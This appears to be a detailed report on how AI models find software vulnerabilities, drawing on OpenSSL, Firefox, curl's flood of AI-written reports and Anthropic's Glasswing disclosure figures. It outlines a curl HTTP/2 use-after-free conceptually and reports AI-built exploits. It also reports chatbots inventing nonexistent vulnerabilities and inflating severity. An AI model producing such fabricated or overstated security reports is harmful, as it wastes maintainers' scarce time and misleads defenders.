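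Between a flaw's first report and its publication, others can find it too, and a criminal who did would not report it. Hamza reported the Moderate flaw 105 days before OpenSSL published it. The April release fixed an out-of-bounds read that AISLE had reported on 6 January and that Alex Gaynor of Anthropic had independently reported on 10 March, four weeks before the fix came out.

There is little sign that criminals have used such a head start against OpenSSL. As of mid-November 2026, stack.watch shows only one OpenSSL flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, Heartbleed, from 2014.

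### Firefox

Firefox is also heavily examined, and its developer, Mozilla, has fuzzed it for many years. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Anthropic's staff started the model on the JavaScript engine and then widened the search to nearly 6,000 C++ files. They sent Mozilla 112 reports, so about one in five was a vulnerability. Most of the rest were ordinary bugs.

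Anthropic noted that the 14 flaws equaled almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. This ratio is a good measure of speed because it compares two weeks' work with the previous year's total. It doesn't show what fraction of Firefox's new flaws AI found, because the 14 were not among the flaws fixed in 2025 and the ratio leaves out what everyone else found in early 2026.

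In early 2026, Claude was far better at finding Firefox flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic tested exploitation, which OpenSSL's credits do not measure, in several hundred attempts that cost about $4,000 in model fees. Claude produced a working exploit in only two cases. Those exploits worked in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to get past the sandbox.

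The gap between discovery and exploitation seen in March closed within about a month. In April, Anthropic repeated the exploit test with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it had released only to selected organisations. Anthropic counted 181 working exploits, compared with two from Opus 4.6, again with the sandbox absent.

Mozilla also found many more vulnerabilities with the newer model. It announced that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had helped to find, and later said it had rated 180 of them high severity. That is more than twice as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla put its total for April at 423 security bugs, so the 271 made up about 64%. Both counts are from the same month, so this is a true share, unlike the earlier "fifth".

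The Firefox count of 271 also has weaknesses. Mozilla's staff ran the search, judged the results and decided what to count, whereas AISLE had to convince another organisation's maintainers. Mozilla also groups many internally discovered bugs under a single CVE identifier, so a count of Firefox CVEs would be far lower. A first pass with a new model picks up flaws that had accumulated over many years, so later months should bring fewer, even if the model keeps improving.

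### Which searches become public

AISLE and Anthropic both chose which projects to search and which results to announce. Fort says AISLE received more than 100 CVEs across more than 30 projects in the second half of 2025 and the first days of 2026. AISLE showcased its OpenSSL results, with headlines about releases in which it had found most of the flaws: 3 of 4 in September, 12 of 12 in January and 5 of 7 in April.

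An example shows how much this kind of selection can explain. Suppose a company searches 30 well-known projects, each of which discloses three flaws in a year, and has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw first. It has a 2.7% chance of finding all three in a particular project, but a 56% chance of doing so in at least one of the 30. It could then announce that it found every flaw the project disclosed that year.

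Selection could easily explain a result like three of four, but 13 of 14 is much harder to explain that way. On the same assumptions, the chance of a result at least that good in any of 30 such projects, with 14 flaws each, is about one in 20,000. This calculation treats each flaw as independent. In practice one good search can find several at once, so the true chance is higher, but it is still low enough that AISLE's system must have been unusually good at searching OpenSSL.

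Failed searches are harder to allow for, because companies have little reason to publish them. An exception came in September 2026, when AISLE announced six new flaws in curl and said in the headline that OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. All six were rated Low, and they came from 29 reports. The rivals' failed searches were publicised because they made AISLE look better. If every company had found nothing, none would have had a reason to announce it. The published cases therefore probably overstate how often AI succeeds on well-tested software.

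## curl and the flood of AI-written reports

curl's records give a better idea of how often AI is wrong than the credits for OpenSSL and Firefox, which show little about its mistakes. The project tries to publish every security report it receives, including the bad ones, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has posted running totals for years.

curl is a small project for its reach. Stenberg, in *Tag Archives*, a collection of his posts about HackerOne, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and printers. In mid-2025 the security team had seven members. Stenberg worked on curl full time, but he wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it.

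### Invented vulnerabilities

curl began its bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. By the start of 2024 it had received 415 reports. The team had confirmed 64 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities and classed 77 as informative, which usually meant ordinary bugs. The other two-thirds described no real problem, but most were easy to recognise and took little time.

Language models made bad reports look much better. In autumn 2023, the day before curl was due to disclose a serious flaw, a HackerOne user wrongly reported that the code changes for it had already leaked onto the internet. The user had relied on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which had combined details of older flaws into a new one that did not exist.

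A report from 28 December 2023 took longer to dismiss. It described a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. The English was good, the sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne, and the report included a proposed fix. Stenberg spent nineteen minutes reading the code three times, couldn't find the overflow and asked where it was. He closed the report that afternoon, after several more exchanges in which the sender invented answers.

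Reports like these, which people soon called "AI slop", take more work to reject than obvious rubbish because somebody has to keep looking until they are sure there is no vulnerability. They also grew longer. Stenberg mentions one of 736 lines in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, an issue of his weekly email.

### From 15% valid to under 5%

curl received 181 reports in 2025, up from 86 in 2024, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*. The share that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from over 15% in earlier years to below 5%. In *A curl 2025 review* (2025), Stenberg counted nine published CVEs for the year, all of low or medium severity.

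The running total obscured this decline. Stenberg, who posts as bagder, reported in *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in* that 78 of 520 reports over six years were confirmed vulnerabilities, still 15%. A few months later, in July 2025, he put the share for that year alone at about 5%.

In the first half of 2025, about 20% of the reports were obvious slop and 5% described real vulnerabilities. About three-quarters were neither. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the people who sent those reports too, but he couldn't be sure. The fall in the valid share therefore reflects a general decline in report quality, and AI caused some unknown part of it.

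The flood was also worse at curl than at other open-source projects that paid bounties. HackerOne found that report volumes at projects such as Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the same four quarters. Stenberg thought the money explained much of curl's trouble, but those projects paid too, and he did not settle on a cause.

### What one real flaw costs

Each report occupied three or four members of curl's team, Stenberg wrote, for anything from half an hour to three hours each. That makes 1.5 to 12 person-hours a report. The cost of finding one real flaw in the inbox is then:

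hours per real flaw = hours per report ÷ share of reports that are real

If each report takes three person-hours to handle, which is towards the low end of Stenberg's range, maintainers spend 20 hours for each real flaw when 15% of reports are valid and 60 hours when 5% are. A volunteer with three hours a week would need 20 weeks to do 60 hours of work. At 12 person-hours a report and 5% valid, each real flaw would take 240 hours.

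By then triage probably cost more than the bounties. The programme paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each, while 60 hours of triage at a hypothetical $50 an hour would cost $3,000. For several years the bounty money had come from the Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne scheme that raises funds from companies, rather than from curl.

Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to send careless reports, not to save money. HackerOne's penalty for invalid reports had not deterred people, because a new user who loses reputation can open another account.

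### The AI findings that curl wanted

During the same months, curl also received some of the most useful bug reports in its history, about bugs that AI had found. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg writes that Big Sleep's August 2025 report of the cookie flaw was, as far as he could tell, the first report made using AI to correctly identify a curl security problem.

In September the researcher Joshua Rogers reported a flaw in the way curl used Kerberos, a login system, with FTP servers. The flaw would have become a CVE, but the surrounding code was already broken and nobody could reach it. curl removed the feature. Rogers then sent a list of more than two hundred other suspected problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. He and Stanislav Fort of AISLE later sent more lists. By mid-October, curl's developers had worked through 809 suspected problems and had confirmed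 and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120 (*[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*).

One was a memory leak that had gone unnoticed for over a decade. If a server sent a login message of the wrong length, curl stopped processing the message without releasing the memory it had used. Another concerned TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol. curl did not check that every packet in a transfer came from the same address, so an attacker on the network could insert their own content. Detecting this flaw requires knowledge of how TFTP is supposed to work.

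The AI tools also checked code that older tools had missed, because they read all of the source without compiling it. A conventional analyser needs a compiled version of the program, and curl supports too many combinations of operating systems and libraries for anyone to compile them all.

Most of the roughly 120 fixes were for ordinary bugs, so the 15% here is not comparable with the 15% of HackerOne reports that used to be vulnerabilities. In *Category Archives*, his collected security posts, Stenberg estimated in May 2026 that AI analysers had led to 200 to 300 fixes and "probably a dozen or more" CVEs. Even if two dozen CVEs had come from the 809 suspected problems, only 3% of those problems would have counted as valid by the HackerOne measure. That rate is no better than the rate among the reports that led him to end the bounty. He still welcomed the lists because they contained few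 outright false alarms, many of the minor points were worth fixing, and he could discuss the findings with two people who understood them.

Some good findings never entered the HackerOne figures. In the week covered by *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, curl received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none. It also received a stream of good reports, some by email, and by then had four CVEs waiting for the January release.

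### Better reports, more work

Reports became less frequent after the payments stopped, although Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that slop had already reached the new inbox on GitHub. He soon regretted the move to GitHub, whose reporting tool didn't let curl publish invalid reports or label them as slop. On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

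In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg said that the slop people had complained about in 2025 was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, the team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, and many of the rest described real bugs. He thought almost every reporter now used AI, judging by the wording and by detailed duplicates that people working alone would not have produced. Reporters rarely named the tool, so a count of AI credits would miss most of this AI use.

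curl had changed its payments and its platform twice in two months, and AI models were improving all the while. Evidence from elsewhere helps to separate these. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, described the same switch from slop to real reports in an interview that Willison (2026) quoted in early April, and dated it to about a month earlier. Maintainers of 27 other projects told Stenberg that they saw the trend too. They included Ruby, whose reports had not risen the year before. His poll was informal and people with a flood to report were more likely to answer it, but a decision about curl's bounty can't have improved the reports sent to Linux. Better AI tools are the likelier cause of the good reports. The end of the payments may still have helped to keep the bad ones away.

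The volume kept growing. On 14 May curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, which *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* compares with two months' worth two years earlier. By late May the average was more than one a day. Applying three person-hours a report to Stenberg's rates gives a rough idea of the load:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 pace, over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 86 | 181 | 365 |
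| Share valid | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Real vulnerabilities | 13 | 9 | 55 |
| Hours of triage | 258 | 543 | 1,095 |
| Triage hours per real vulnerability | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Total hours, if each real one needs 10 more | 388 | 633 | 1,645 |

Triage became three times as efficient between 2025 and 2026, but total work still grew about 2.6-fold. The team can close a false report once somebody disproves it, but for a real one they also have to write a patch, work out which versions are affected, draft an advisory and agree on all of it with the reporter. The ten hours in the last row are a guess, but total work increases with any realistic figure.

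Stenberg wrote in May that he was working more than ever and that his wife had raised concerns about it for the first time. In July the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, except from customers with support contracts.

The reports found real vulnerabilities. Stenberg's figures imply that curl published 18 CVEs from January to late May. *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, from SecurityWeek, reports 18 more in the following release, and *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* lists nine in the September release and 22 for October. That adds up to 67 by mid-October, compared with nine in all of 2025.

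### Mythos and the October flaw

Two of those CVEs show that a count is a poor measure of what AI can do. In May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used it to scan curl for the project. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, curl's team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three others were behaviour that curl already documents, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing".

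That was a reasonable reading of a single scan, but the scan was a hard test because AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already checked the same code, and curl's developers had fixed the bugs those tools found. Stenberg himself pointed out that the first tools had easier bugs to find.

Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a far more serious flaw in curl on 15 September, the same month that AISLE advertised that its rivals had found nothing there. It was the first flaw the curl team had rated High since October 2023. Stenberg wrote that Tong had found it with Anthropic's new OSS Scanner, which he presumed used the company's AI models.

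The flaw is a use-after-free, meaning that the program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. It works roughly like this:

1. curl starts uploading a file to a malicious server over HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers on one connection.
2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, but leaves the connection open.
3. curl shuts the transfer down and frees its record in memory, but one reference to that record survives.
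4. While cleaning up, curl downloads more data from the server into the same memory.
5. curl follows the old reference and treats the server's data as its own record, which includes the address of a function to run. The server can now choose what runs.

Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely. The victim has to upload a file of about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, the memory has to be laid out in a particular way, and the attacker gets only about 23 bytes to work with. The most likely result is a crash. But Tong's report included a packaged environment that reproduced the problem, and the curl project moved its next release up by two weeks. A tally of CVEs counts this flaw the same as each of the 21 less serious flaws fixed alongside it.

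### What the flood did to the records

The number of reports curl received doubled in 2025, while the number of real vulnerabilities stayed low. Reports doubled again in 2026, but this time real vulnerabilities rose several times over. The number of reports alone would not have revealed this difference.

One CVE can also lead to others. According to Stenberg, whenever curl announces a set of fixed flaws, many researchers immediately give them to their AI models and ask for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. Big Sleep found its first SQLite flaw in a similar way. The method is efficient, but a jump in the CVE count may come from one good discovery and the related flaws it led to.

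Overload affects which findings get recorded, and when. A flaw discovered on 2 July 2026 could not enter curl's records before 3 August. Borderline flaws can also be classified as either vulnerabilities or ordinary bugs. In April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided the same afternoon that it was just a bug, as he recounts in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*.

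By October he intended to reject more of them. AI models were producing strange combinations of curl's options that caused unexpected behavior but that real applications were unlikely to use. He would have liked to dismiss low-severity flaws entirely, but a reporter can appeal to the CVE Program, and another authority may then assign a CVE identifier. One such appeal, over web addresses that begin with a dot, lasted from February to June before MITRE sided with curl.

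The changes of rules do the most damage to anyone trying to follow a trend:

| Date in 2026 | What curl changed | Effect on the figures |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Ended payments and moved to GitHub | Fewer reports, and no way to publish invalid ones |
| 1 March | Returned to HackerOne without payments | A different mix of reporters from 2025 |
| 1 July to 3 August | Accepted no reports | A month's gap, with some reports probably postponed |
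| 26 October | Moved low and medium flaws to public GitHub issues | HackerOne's record loses most real flaws |

Since the October change, curl asks anyone who sends a low- or medium-severity flaw to HackerOne to resubmit it on GitHub, and closes the original as "informative" even if the flaw is real. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below High, so curl's valid share on HackerOne could drop close to zero without any change in the quality of the reports.

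### Letting AI do the triage

Other programmes have had the same flood of reports, but quality has not always fallen. Across HackerOne, the share of valid reports held steady as submissions grew. One response is to let AI read the reports first, as the software company Elastic does.

Elastic's AI agrees with a person 85% of the time. If a filter were right that often about both real and false reports, then out of 100 reports, 15 of them real, it would pass about 13 real ones and 13 false ones to the maintainers. At three hours per report, the maintainers would spend about 77 hours instead of 300, or 6 hours per real flaw found instead of 20. However, the filter would also discard about two real flaws that a person would have caught.

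That could be enough to keep a project like curl from closing for a month. But whether the filter is worth using depends on which two flaws it discards. A filter that discards strange-looking reports might well reject a report of something like the HTTP/2 flaw, which needs an unlikely sequence of events. Attackers who already know about a flaw also benefit if the filter rejects somebody else's report of it.

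Filtering also changes the statistics. In this example, the valid share of the reports that people read rises from 15% to 50%, even though the senders have not improved.

### Is a rising valid share a good sign?

The share of valid reports looks like a useful indicator because sending more reports of the same quality should not raise it. Its recovery at curl from under 5% to 15–16% also coincided with what maintainers of other projects described as a real improvement in AI-written reports.

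But curl's share was also about 15% before 2024, when people did most of the searching. That share then meant about 13 real vulnerabilities a year, compared with a pace of about 55 now. Someone tracking only the share would miss this increase and conclude that AI had brought curl back to normal.

The share of valid reports can also rise for reasons unrelated to skill. If curl received 100 reports, 5 of them valid, and ending payments deterred 60 of the invalid ones, the valid share would rise from 5% to 12.5% even if no one got better at finding flaws.

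Better tools can even lower the share of reports that are valid. If ten people run the same capable model on curl and all report the same flaw, the team confirms one report and closes nine as duplicates, for a valid share of 10%. If only one of them had the model, the share would be 100%. Stenberg's plan to reject more far-fetched flaws will lower the share further. Comparing programmes is also unreliable, because XBOW's accepted share of 49% came mostly from company websites with their own rules about what to accept.

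The share is more useful alongside the number of confirmed flaws, their severity and the dates on which the rules changed. curl publishes all of these, which few programmes do. But the share had already recovered by April 2026, five months before Tong reported the HTTP/2 flaw. With more than one report arriving a day, one more valid report would barely have changed the share.

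## Counting the CVEs credited to AI

curl publishes nearly every report it receives, but for most software the public sees only the CVE records. Anyone who wants to know how many flaws AI has found across all software therefore has to search those records for the names of AI systems. The answer depends heavily on who filled in the credits.

### What the credits field contains

The authority that publishes a CVE record enters each name in the credits field as free text and can add a role, such as finder, reporter or tool. Authorities differ in how they credit AI. For example, curl credited Big Sleep by name, while OpenSSL credited only AISLE's staff.

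Mosk examined all 176,384 CVEs published from January 2024 to October 2026 and found that fewer than half had a finder named in the official record. Adding names from other sources, including the advisories of 17 vendors, two disclosure programmes and three databases of open-source advisories, raised the share to 73%. A search of the official credits alone therefore misses at least three in ten of the CVEs whose finder is publicly known.

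Mosk's larger collection contains 41,299 different finders: 39,597 people, 1,649 teams and only 14 AI systems, with automated tools and anonymous finders making up the rest. Each AI system counts once, however many flaws it found. If a person leaves most of the search to a model but the credit names only the person, Mosk's figures count only the person.

Even a credit that names an AI company can be hard to classify. CVE-2026-21536 credits XBOW, which could mean the AI system, the company's staff or both.

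### Five ways to credit Anthropic

In April 2026 Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security-data company VulnCheck, searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic". VulnCheck reports 75 matches. In 35 of them, the flaw was in Anthropic's own products or in software that connects to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, in five different ways:

| Credit | CVEs | Software |
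|---|---|---|
| Seven named people "using Claude from Anthropic" | 28 | Firefox |
| "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" | 9 | wolfSSL, NGINX |
| "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" | 1 | FreeBSD |
| "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" | 1 | wolfSSL |
| Two AISLE researchers and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic | 1 | OpenSSL |

A search for "Claude" would miss the last two. One of them, among the most serious flaws on the list, is in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would let an attacker forge a bank website's certificate. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found it and built an exploit for it, but the credit lists only Carlini.

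The wording of a credit also reveals little about how autonomously the model worked. The credits for the FreeBSD flaw and the Firefox flaws both name people "using Claude". Anthropic said Mythos Preview found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw entirely by itself, but for the Firefox flaws, Anthropic's staff chose which parts of the browser an earlier model should search.

### VulnCheck's list of 1,061

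In July, Garrity (2026) attributed a much larger number of vulnerabilities, 1,061, to "AI-assisted discovery" in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. He wanted to know how many of them attackers had used. He built the list by merging his own tally of CVEs credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks AI-assisted discoveries more generally.

The merged list probably covers Anthropic better than its competitors. Garrity's tally draws on CVE records, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux code and Anthropic's own disclosures, and he checks advisories by hand for anything he missed. Flaws found with other companies' models are on the list only if Berkeley's project recorded them.

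Garrity did not define "assisted", and the term covers a wide range of AI involvement. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of his report, names the messaging server Apache ActiveMQ among the affected products. Naveen Sunkavally found a flaw in ActiveMQ by giving Claude a few basic prompts and a running copy of the server to test against. Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*, quotes Sunkavally's description of the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". A flaw that Claude found alone would count the same, and so might one that a person found and a chatbot only wrote up, since no definition excludes it.

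VulnCheck's other figures imply that authorities published about 35,000 CVEs in the first half of 2026. The list therefore covers at most about 3% of them, and less if it includes older CVEs, which Garrity did not rule out.

AI's real share was probably much higher. By May, Chrome's CVE count was up 563% on the year before. Garrity suspected AI was the reason, but Google had not confirmed which tools it had used. Most of curl's reporters probably used AI, but they rarely named their tools.

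### Two streams of findings from Project Glasswing

Most companies reveal only the flaws that reach publication. Anthropic also publishes figures for the earlier stages of its own search, so readers can see how many AI findings never become CVEs.

The search is part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. The programme gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software before attackers had a comparable model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with another of its programmes in October and created three tiers of access.

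Anthropic has also been scanning open-source projects itself, and those findings are separate from its partners'. In May, it announced that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla had found its 271 in Firefox. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic attributes the 10,000 to itself and its partners together, so the figure may include vulnerabilities from its own scans.

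Outsiders can't check the partners' total because no public list of these flaws exists. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that a flaw Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own software and quietly fixes never appears in Anthropic's figures.

The larger totals in the news come from Anthropic's own scans, which had covered more than 1,000 open-source projects by May. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Glasswing had enabled researchers to find 37,966 vulnerabilities by November. Most of these are unconfirmed, and the total excludes the partners' private findings.

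### From 37,966 candidates to 629 fixes

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic try to reproduce some candidates and write reports on those they confirm. Anthropic sends others straight to the maintainers without this check, in many cases because the maintainers asked for every candidate.

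The November figures below are from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. Most of the May figures are from Anthropic's announcement that month and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that preserved the dashboard's original wording.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | What share is that in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | |
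| Reviewed by outside firms | | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported after confirmation | 467 | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 8% of candidates |
| All reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 | 12% of those reported |
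| CVE identifiers assigned | | 230 | At most 5% of those reported |

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 134 had reached a maintainer by November, 17 had a fix and 6 had a CVE identifier. Nobody outside Anthropic had looked at most of the other 994, so they were not necessarily false alarms. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company has too few people to validate what its models find. The firms had also confirmed 4,147 findings that Anthropic had not reported by this route. Some were duplicates or bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but many were still unreported because nobody had had time.

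The trend depends heavily on which stage is counted. From May to November, candidates rose by 65%, reports roughly tripled and fixes rose more than sixfold. None of these increases cleanly measures how much the AI improved, because Anthropic kept scanning, its later totals include newer models, and maintainers had five more months to write fixes. The number of fixes is more reliable than the candidate count, which contains the most unchecked claims, but it lags by months.

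### How many of the findings are real

Anthropic's 94% confirmation rate applies only to the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe, so these were not a random sample. A finding counts as confirmed even if somebody had already reported the bug or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because ordinary users can't reach the faulty code.

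curl's experience was much less favourable. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at 34 reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner that curl had published. curl's team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were, all of low severity. Nine were still undecided. That makes six out of 25, or 24%.

The 94% and the 24% can both be correct, because the firms judge whether a bug is real, while curl's team judges whether it is a vulnerability under the project's own rules. Maintainers who opt in also check the scanner's findings themselves, so curl was doing work that the firms do for other projects.

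These two rates give a rough range for the number of real flaws Anthropic has reported. If the 3,225 unreviewed reports were right as often as the reviewed ones, about 3,000 would describe real flaws. At curl's rate, fewer than 800 would. Adding the 1,862 confirmed reports gives a total of about 2,600 to 4,900. curl is unusually well tested, so the low end is probably too pessimistic.

Claude also overrates severity. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own figures from May show a smaller gap. Reviewers agreed with Claude's severity rating for 62% of the 1,752 findings it had rated high or critical.

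So a headline count of "thousands of high-severity flaws" can shrink a lot depending on who rated them. Anthropic accounted for this in May by using the reviewers' rate to reduce Claude's estimate of 6,202 such flaws to nearly 3,900.

### Has Anthropic's search led to 217 fixes or 629?

Anthropic also keeps a ledger, a public list with one entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries:

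| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

VulnCheck based its criticism on this list. It noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since early September but only 15 fixes, and called the result "a staggering failure".

The dashboard's count of fixed flaws, by contrast, rose from 421 to 629 over the same period, an increase of 208. Cornelißen explains that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The higher number is therefore the better estimate of how many flaws are fixed, but it may still be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic then has to find the change itself.

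Anthropic uses "duplicate" in the ledger for a finding that turns out to be the same bug as another of its own, and Claude had reported many bugs more than once. VulnCheck also seems to have misread this term. The number of duplicates had jumped from two in September, and Garrity took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic's totals for reported and acknowledged findings fell between October and November because it removed the repeats. If repeats were as common among the 37,966 candidates as in the ledger, about 8,500 of the candidates would be repeats.

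Garrity's underlying worry is still reasonable. He calculated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that, at its initial pace, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all the candidates it had in May. Other researchers, or attackers, could find many of the same flaws in that time. Later, in September, he found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

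### Could the ledger date discoveries earlier?

The ledger could make AI discoveries a more timely signal because Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding before it releases the full report. A hash is a short code calculated from the report. Nobody can work backwards from it to the flaw, and any change to the report would produce a different hash. When Anthropic releases the report, readers can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had already written that exact report when it published the hash.

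Anthropic adds hashes to the ledger in occasional batches, and it added nothing for about three months after the launch in May. The dates beside the entries come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash, so a hash proves only that Anthropic had the finding by the time it published the batch. If it published each hash on the day of discovery, outsiders could track the rate of discovery without waiting for the fixes.

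The ledger also contains only 193 findings that Anthropic has yet to report. The company had thousands of confirmed findings it had not reported, so most of the backlog does not appear in any public record.

### How many CVEs does Anthropic have?

By November, there were at least three defensible CVE counts for Anthropic. The company's dashboard counted 230 in total but listed only 95 by identifier, because Anthropic withholds an identifier until the disclosure period for that flaw has ended. VulnCheck had tracked 442.

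VulnCheck's number is higher partly because Garrity includes any CVE he can attribute to Anthropic, not just those from its open-source scans. His list began with the 40 from April, 28 of which were Firefox flaws that Mozilla had published before Glasswing was announced, so not all 442 are results of Glasswing. His narrower July figure was 126 published CVEs from Anthropic's 23,019 candidates, or about 0.5%. The rise from 126 to 442 may partly reflect this difference in scope.

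CVEs are also an inconsistent unit. The dashboard shows four findings with two CVE identifiers each, including one in FreeBSD and one in wolfSSL, so a count of CVEs would count each of them twice. Many other findings have no CVE. Across the ledger, maintainers and authorities had issued 503 GitHub Security Advisories, more than twice the number of CVEs. These are notices that a project can publish through the code-hosting site GitHub. Some findings have both an advisory and a CVE.

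Anthropic's lists have not always matched. In September, Garrity counted 82 CVEs in the main ledger but 70 in the separate CVE list. The FreeBSD flaw, the best-known early result, was missing from the ledger in June but appears on the November dashboard.

### Why credits can be too low

Delay is the most predictable cause. Anthropic generally allows maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Publication can take longer when maintainers and numbering authorities are overloaded. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) described backlogs in checking reports and publishing records, and some had seen report volumes rise tenfold or more. A faster rise in discoveries could therefore delay their credits.

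Companies also find many flaws in their own products without saying how they found each one. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and attributed the surge to AI discovery, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). That statement doesn't identify which of the 622 flaws AI found, so nobody can add them individually to a list of AI credits.

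Outside researchers may also not disclose that they used AI, because maintainers who have received a lot of slop may be suspicious of a report that mentions it. But AI companies benefit from naming their models, and Anthropic has a policy of clearly labelling reports that originate from AI. A ranking of models by number of credits would partly reflect how consistently their users disclose them, and the total could rise only because disclosure became normal.

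### Why credits can be too high

Credits can also overstate AI's contribution. "Using Claude" could mean that the model did everything, or that a skilled person chose the target, recognised the one promising lead among many poor ones and built the proof. Sunkavally said that Claude often found interesting things that weren't worth reporting. A count of AI-assisted flaws doesn't include his judgement about which findings to pursue.

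Marketing makes this worse, since a company can publicise totals that nobody else can check. In June, Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details. The ledger has since become more informative, but the partners' 10,000 flaws are still just as hard to verify. The critics have interests too. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen notes, and its November review used the least flattering count of fixes.

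Credits probably understate how often AI helps to find flaws, since most of HackerOne's hunters now use AI, while VulnCheck's list covers at most 3% of CVEs. They probably also overstate how often AI works alone, because people chose the targets or checked the results in most of the credited cases where the process is public. The overstatement matters more for forecasting autonomous attacks, because an attacker without skilled people to do this work may get much worse results from the same model.

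### Flaws in code that AI wrote

Some "AI CVEs" are vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced into software, rather than ones that AI found. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* (2026) identified 78 of these for the period from May 2025 to late March 2026, 43 of them high or critical severity.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* (2026) describes the method. The researchers start with the code change that fixed a flaw and trace the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them. They then look for signs that an AI tool wrote that earlier change, and use a language model to check that it caused the flaw. The count misses flaws without a public fix, and about three-quarters of the 46,831 advisories they scanned had none. It also misses flaws in AI-written code that carries no mark of the tool.

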